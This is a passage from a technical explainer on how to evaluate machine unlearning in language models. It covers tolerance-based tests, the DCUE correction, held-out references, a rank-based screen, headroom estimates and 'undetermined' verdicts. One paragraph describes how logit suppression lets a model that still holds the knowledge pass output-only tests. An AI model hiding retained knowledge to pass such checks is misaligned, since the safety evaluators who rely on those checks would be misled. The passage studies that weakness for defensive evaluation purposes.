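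Yang and Yeung's revised test shows the effect. They replaced the fixed limits with limits relative to the retrained and original models, using each family's retraining noise as the tolerance. With these limits, 38 of the 820 unlearned models passed, in 15 of the 45 cells. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, which had the largest retraining noise, at 2.92 nats. When they used the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, for every family, only four models passed. Their tolerance is probably also generous because it describes how much a single fact varies between retrainings, but they applied it to the median of four facts, which should vary less.

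In the 15 cells where at least one model passed, the best model by the revised test was on average 0.80 nats from the retrained model on unseen wordings. Choosing by KL on familiar wordings would have given an average distance of 5.17 nats. Yang and Yeung do not treat this as a fair comparison, because only the revised test selects for closeness on unseen wordings. The 5.17-nat distance is still good evidence against choosing a model by familiar wordings alone.

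Even with a well-chosen tolerance, a model can pass the test if its answers are deliberately suppressed. Yang and Yeung took the original models, which still had all their knowledge, and subtracted 10 from the raw score of every token in the answers meant to be forgotten, before the scores were converted to probabilities. In 12 of the 45 cells, this brought the answers close enough to the retrained model's level for the altered model to pass every part of the test that used only its outputs. Relearning would have revealed almost immediately that the model still had the knowledge.

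When several unlearned models are available, each from a separately trained original, the evaluator can test their average. The whole confidence interval for its difference from the retrained models has to lie within the tolerance. Finding no significant difference is not enough, since a small or noisy experiment will often find none. An average difference of 0.6 nats with an interval from −0.4 to 1.6 would fail a tolerance of 1.2 nats, while the same average with an interval from 0.2 to 1.0 would pass. A safety team can apply the upper limit alone.

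## Measuring when no retrained model is available

Setting a tolerance from five retrained models is practical only when the models are small. Nobody will retrain a large commercial language model even once to check a single deletion. Kim and colleagues needed more than three days to retrain even an image classifier with 1,000 classes, while the quickest unlearning methods took about half an hour. A developer who did retrain would have little use for the unlearned model. Miao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* that the retrained model would already satisfy the deletion request.

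Yoon and colleagues would accept a smaller-scale retraining study in such cases. If the evaluator cannot retrain any model, four substitutes remain, each of which relies on an assumption about how a retrained model would have behaved.

| Substitute | Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The original model alone | The farther a model has moved from the original, the more it has forgotten | Damaged models, and forget sets whose removal should change little |
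| A checkpoint from before the forget set | Later training did not change how the model handles facts it has never seen | Later training on similar material |
| That checkpoint, corrected with held-out examples | Later training affected the held-out examples and the forget set equally | Poorly matched examples, and damaged models |
| Facts the model never learned | A retrained model would find the forgotten facts as hard as these | Facts that the retained data imply |

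### Distance from the original

Kim and colleagues call evaluation without a retrained model an open challenge, but suggest that similarity between the activations of the unlearned and original models could serve as a proxy. Their results show that this proxy can mislead. When they removed 100 random classes from ImageNet, the retrained model was still about 88% similar to the original. An evaluator who took low similarity as a sign of forgetting would therefore score perfect unlearning poorly and score gradient ascent, which had wrecked the model, very well.

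Aiming for 88% instead would not solve the problem, because the right figure depends on the forget set. That figure fell when the researchers removed classes that resembled the test images, and finding it for a new forget set requires a retrained model. Distance from the original model can show that a procedure did almost nothing, but not that it did the right thing.

### Correcting an earlier checkpoint

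Miao and colleagues start from a checkpoint saved before training on the forget set and try to correct for the later training it missed. Their method, Distribution Correction-based Unlearning Evaluation (DCUE), applies to models fine-tuned from an openly available base model. It uses questions held out of fine-tuning to measure the effect of the fine-tuning data outside the forget set.

1. A language model picks out the core tokens of each answer, the few that carry the fact. In "The author of the Harry Potter series is J.K. Rowling", these are the tokens of the name.
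2. The evaluator records the probability that the base model and the unlearned model give to each core token, both on the forget set and on the unused validation questions.
3. For each set of questions, the evaluator measures the gap between the two models' probabilities with D, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic behind TOFU's forget quality.
4. The evaluator subtracts the validation gap from the forget gap, stopping at zero, and converts the result into a p-value. A high p-value counts as successful unlearning.

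Suppose D is 0.30 on the forget set and 0.25 on the validation questions, with 400 scores from each model. Without the correction, the p-value is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is a clear failure. The correction reduces D to 0.05 and raises the p-value to 0.70, enough to pass comfortably. Most of the apparent difference came from fine-tuning in general, which a retrained model would also have gone through.

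To test the correction, the researchers drew 100 random validation sets and compared DCUE's p-values with those from a real retrained model. The two agreed closely, with one outlier in 200 comparisons for Phi-1.5 and none for Llama-2-7B. These comparisons covered only the original and retrained models, so they show that DCUE can distinguish full knowledge from none, but it is less certain how DCUE handles a partly unlearned model.

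The subtraction can also let a model pass when unlearning has badly damaged it. If the model gives every core token a probability near zero, its gap from the base model will be about as large on the validation questions as on the forget set, so subtracting one from the other leaves almost nothing. DCUE therefore needs a separate test of general ability.

Its p-values can also make progress look larger than it is. When 20% of the data was to be unlearned from Llama-2-7B, the best method raised the p-value from 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ to 3 × 10⁻⁴², a factor of nearly 700 million. The usual formula implies that D fell by only about 9%. The retrained model's p-value was 1.00, so the method had closed very little of the gap.

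DCUE cannot test the removal of anything the base model learned in pretraining, which includes most hazardous knowledge. Miao and colleagues accept this limit because they expect deletion requests to concern private fine-tuning data.

### Unseen examples and the original model

If the developer held back some examples before training, the original model's behavior on them can be used to estimate how a retrained model should treat the forget set, since neither model was trained on the examples in question. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) uses this behavior as the target for an unlearning method, and its results also show how well the behavior would work as a reference for measurement. The table compares accuracies on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes, when the forget set is a random share of the training images.

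| Share forgotten | Original model, unseen test images | Retrained model, forgotten images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61.2% | 61.5% |
| 10% | 61.0% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 61.2% | 48.3% |

The estimate is very accurate for a small random forget set. It is 13 points too high when the forget set is half the data, because a model trained on half the images is worse at recognizing images in general.

This stand-in is also better for averages than for single examples. Mirlach and colleagues found that the original and retrained models often gave different probabilities on individual held-out images, but only 3–12% of that disagreement remained when predictions were averaged over batches of 128 images. They also found that the stand-in was weaker when the model had to forget a whole class. The original model recognizes new photographs of airplanes because it has learned about airplanes, whereas a model retrained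 without that class has not. Similarly, a language model's score on unseen virology questions does not estimate the score of a model that never studied virology. Held-out examples therefore suit requests to delete individual records much better than attempts to remove a subject.

### The base-anchored screen

Yang and Yeung's *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* tests unlearning with two models, the unlearned model under test (the candidate) and the base model from before it was taught the facts to be forgotten. Those facts are invented, and the controls are other invented facts of the same kind that no model ever trained on.

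For each fact, the evaluator computes the loss on the right answer, in wordings that neither training nor unlearning used, and subtracts the base model's loss from the candidate's:

difference = loss of candidate − loss of base model

A negative difference means that the candidate finds the answer easier than the base model did. Here are four hypothetical facts, with losses in nats:

| Fact | Base model | Candidate | Difference |
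|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten fact 1 | 9.0 | 6.1 | −2.9 |
| Forgotten fact 2 | 7.2 | 5.4 | −1.8 |
| Control 1 | 8.8 | 8.5 | −0.3 |
| Control 2 | 5.1 | 5.5 | +0.4 |

Control 2 was easy to guess from the start, so the candidate's lower loss on it may not mean that the model knows it better than forgotten fact 1. Subtracting the base model's loss removes the advantage of being easy to guess. Damage to the model distorts this comparison less than it would distort a simple comparison of losses, because it tends to raise the differences for forgotten facts and controls alike. The original model would be a bad choice for the subtraction because it knows the forgotten facts but not the controls, so the baseline would already contain the gap being tested.

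The evaluator then ranks all the differences from lowest to highest. If the candidate has forgotten the facts it was meant to forget, their differences should be scattered among those of the controls. If they cluster at the low end, a one-sided Mann–Whitney test gives a small p-value and the screen rejects the candidate.

### How many controls the screen needs

With too few facts, this test can never reject anything. Suppose there are m forgotten facts and n controls. If the two kinds really are alike, every way of placing the forgotten facts in the ranking is equally likely, and the number of ways is

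C(m + n, m) = (m + n)! / (m! × n!)

Evidence of surviving knowledge is strongest when all the forgotten facts come first in the ranking. Only one arrangement does that, so the smallest possible p-value is 1 / C(m + n, m).

An evaluator who tests many candidates also has to guard against rejecting a good one by chance. Yang and Yeung use Holm's method, which starts with the smallest p-value among K candidates and rejects that candidate only if the p-value is at most α/K, where α is the overall error rate. If that candidate survives, so do all the others. The test can therefore reject a candidate only if

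1 / C(m + n, m) ≤ α/K

or, turned over,

C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

With 20 candidates and an error rate of 0.05, the right-hand side is 20/0.05 = 400.

| Forgotten facts | Controls | Possible arrangements | Smallest p-value | Can it reject any of 20 candidates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 0.014 | No |
| 4 | 7 | 330 | 0.0030 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.0020 | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.0002 | Yes |
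| 1 | 399 | 400 | 0.0025 | Yes |

With four facts and four controls, all 20 candidates pass even if they all remember everything. In the experiments, the screen rejected none of 820 candidates with four controls but 498 of them with 16, so a developer who reported only the four-control result would have seemed to have 820 successes.

Adding controls is easier than adding forgotten facts, because the evaluator only has to run the models on the controls, while adding forgotten facts changes what the original model trains on. With 20 candidates, someone checking a single telephone number could still meet the requirement of 400 arrangements by using 399 invented numbers as controls. With one candidate, the requirement falls to 20 arrangements, which three forgotten facts and three controls provide.

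Meeting the condition makes a rejection possible but doesn't make it likely. If a model remembers only one of four facts, the three it has forgotten will be scattered among the controls and the model will probably pass. The screen detects a general shift across the forget set, so an evaluator worried about one particular secret needs to test that secret separately.

### What a pass is worth

Yang and Yeung checked the screen on models whose knowledge they controlled, using a sealed set of wordings that they scored only once. Across their 45 combinations of model and random seed, the screen rejected the original model every time and accepted the retrained model 44 times. The screen doesn't need a retrained model to run; they used one only to check it. This is a strong record for detecting ordinary, unhidden knowledge in models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

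Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Of the 322 candidates that passed, only 28% were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts, allowing 0.93 nats for retraining noise. The median gap between forgotten facts and controls was 1.93 nats. Some candidates may have kept knowledge that a test with four facts was too weak to detect. Others may have overshot by making the forgotten facts less likely than the controls, which a one-sided test can't detect.

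Any test of outputs alone can pass a model whose knowledge is intact, because no finite list of questions covers every way of asking. Such a test is still useful for screening out failures among models that developers made in good faith. Claiming that the knowledge is gone from the weights also requires relearning tests or measurements of activations.

The same controls can help with relearning tests. An evaluator can teach the unlearned model the forgotten facts together with an equal number of new facts of the same kind and difficulty. If the model learns the forgotten facts faster, something about them probably survived. Equal speed is weaker evidence that they are gone, because suppression can slow relearning and cancel out the advantage from any surviving knowledge.

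### When the retained data give the answer away

The screen assumes that a retrained model's loss would be as high on the forgotten facts as on the controls. This assumption failed when Yang and Yeung applied the screen to Phi-1.5 models trained on TOFU, with 40 forgotten questions and 40 new questions as controls. The retrained model had a loss of about 0.5 to 2 nats on the forgotten questions and about 8 nats on the new ones. Its loss on the forgotten questions was low because TOFU's answers share a style that it had learned from the other fictional authors in the dataset.

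No unlearning method could or should have closed that gap. The screen rejected all 16 candidates under each of three random seeds, with p-values as low as 7 × 10⁻¹⁵, but a perfectly unlearned model would probably have failed too. The screen had more than enough questions this time, so a developer who looked only at the p-values might have taken them as overwhelming evidence that the knowledge had survived.

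The researchers generalize this in a theorem about identifiability, which asks whether the available measurements determine the quantity one wants to know. The quantity here is the retrained model's loss on the forgotten facts. Suppose an evaluator must choose among several unlearned models, and knows three things:

- each candidate's loss on the forgotten facts
- the original model's losses on never-learned facts
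- how close each candidate comes to the original after relearning the forget set.

Under certain assumptions, a rule based on these measurements can always choose an adequate candidate if and only if the measurements determine the retrained model's loss.

One half of the proof describes how to choose a candidate. If the evaluator can calculate the retrained model's loss, they discard every candidate with a lower loss and choose the remaining one that comes closest to the original after relearning. This half assumes that closeness after relearning identifies a good candidate.

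The other half uses two situations that look the same to the evaluator. Suppose one candidate has a loss of 1 nat on facts about Carmen Montenegro and another has a loss of 8. In the first situation, reviews in the retain set reveal the facts, so a retrained model would have a loss of 1. In the second, there are no such reviews, so its loss would be 8. If all three measurements are the same in both situations, any fixed rule must choose the same candidate in both. Assuming no candidate is good enough in both situations, that choice will be wrong in one of them.

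Yang and Yeung acknowledge that these assumptions are strong. The theorem also covers only evaluators limited to the listed measurements. Someone who can examine the weights, or who knows exactly how the developer trained the model, may do better.

Better controls can also help. DCUE gave the retrained model a passing score on TOFU, where the screen rejected every candidate. The most likely reason is that Miao and colleagues took their validation questions from the same pool as the fine-tuning questions, so a fine-tuned model could guess the answers about as well as a retrained model guesses the forget set. But the tests also differ in other ways, and nobody has isolated the cause. Still, a developer who expects deletion requests would benefit from holding back a random sample of records before training, because controls written afterward may lack the features that make the real records easy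 to guess.

### Putting the evidence in the prompt

An evaluator can estimate in advance whether the retained data give the facts away. Yang and Yeung define the headroom as

headroom = loss of retrained model − loss of original model

with both losses measured on the forgotten facts. If it is large, training on the forget set gave the original model knowledge that a retrained model would lack. If it is near zero, a retrained model would know the facts almost as well, and there is little for unlearning to remove.

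Without a retrained model, they replace the first term with the loss of the base model when its prompt contains the retained passages that bear on the fact:

estimated headroom = loss of base model, given the evidence − loss of original model

Suppose the original model has a loss of 1.2 nats on Montenegro's genre. If the retained passages don't help the base model predict the genre, its loss might be 7.5 nats, for an estimated headroom of 6.3. If the passages include reviews describing novels set in past centuries, its loss might fall to 1.8 nats and the estimated headroom to 0.6.

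The researchers tested the estimate on invented facts that other training documents implied to five different degrees, with five seeds each, and retrained a model every time for comparison. The estimate had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the retrained results, but it was off by 1.7 nats on average. It can therefore distinguish 6.3 nats from 0.6, but not 0.6 from zero. Among facts with plenty of headroom, it did not predict how well the selection of candidates would work.

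The evaluator first has to find the relevant passages, which was easy in an experiment where the researchers had planted them. In a pretraining corpus, the clues may be spread over thousands of documents, too many for a prompt. Treutlein and colleagues also found that a model can learn things from training that it fails to infer from the same material in a prompt. In both cases the estimate would be too high, because the evaluator would expect a retrained model to know less than it would.

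### When to report "undetermined"

Even a perfect deletion can leave no visible change. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models on two datasets to test whether an evaluator could tell when retraining had left out a single example. A membership inference attack limited to few false alarms missed many of these deletions, although retraining had made them all exact. For 7.8% of the examples, the deletion became detectable only when the evaluator examined more of the model's internal numbers. If a test finds no clear change, unlearning may therefore have failed, or it may have worked without the test detecting it.

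Whether an evaluator can identify a deletion can depend on what they count. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained simple models to generate colored shapes from a set of 256 combinations, leaving out one combination each time. An evaluator who counted the colors and the shapes separately in 1,020 outputs could not reliably identify any of the 256 deletions, but one who counted the combinations in the same outputs identified all of them.

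An evaluator without a retrained model should therefore have a third verdict besides "pass" and "fail". Yang and Yeung build one into their procedure, which returns "uncertified" when its conditions are not met. "Undetermined" is the right report in at least these cases:

- There are too few facts or controls for the test to reject anything.
- The estimated headroom is close to zero, or too uncertain to tell from zero.
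- The controls differ from the forgotten facts in ways that affect how easy they are to guess.
- The test cannot distinguish the original model from one known to lack comparable material.
- Two reasonable substitutes lead to opposite conclusions, and nothing shows which one is closer to a retrained model.

The report should name the reason, because the remedies differ. If there are too few controls, the developer can add more in an afternoon. If the headroom is near zero, adding controls won't help, and the developer has to retrain at least a small model or make a different claim, such as non-disclosure.

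An undetermined result should not count as a pass. For a hazardous subject, a safety team has to plan as if the model still has the knowledge, and keep any other safeguards it would have used if it had not tried unlearning.
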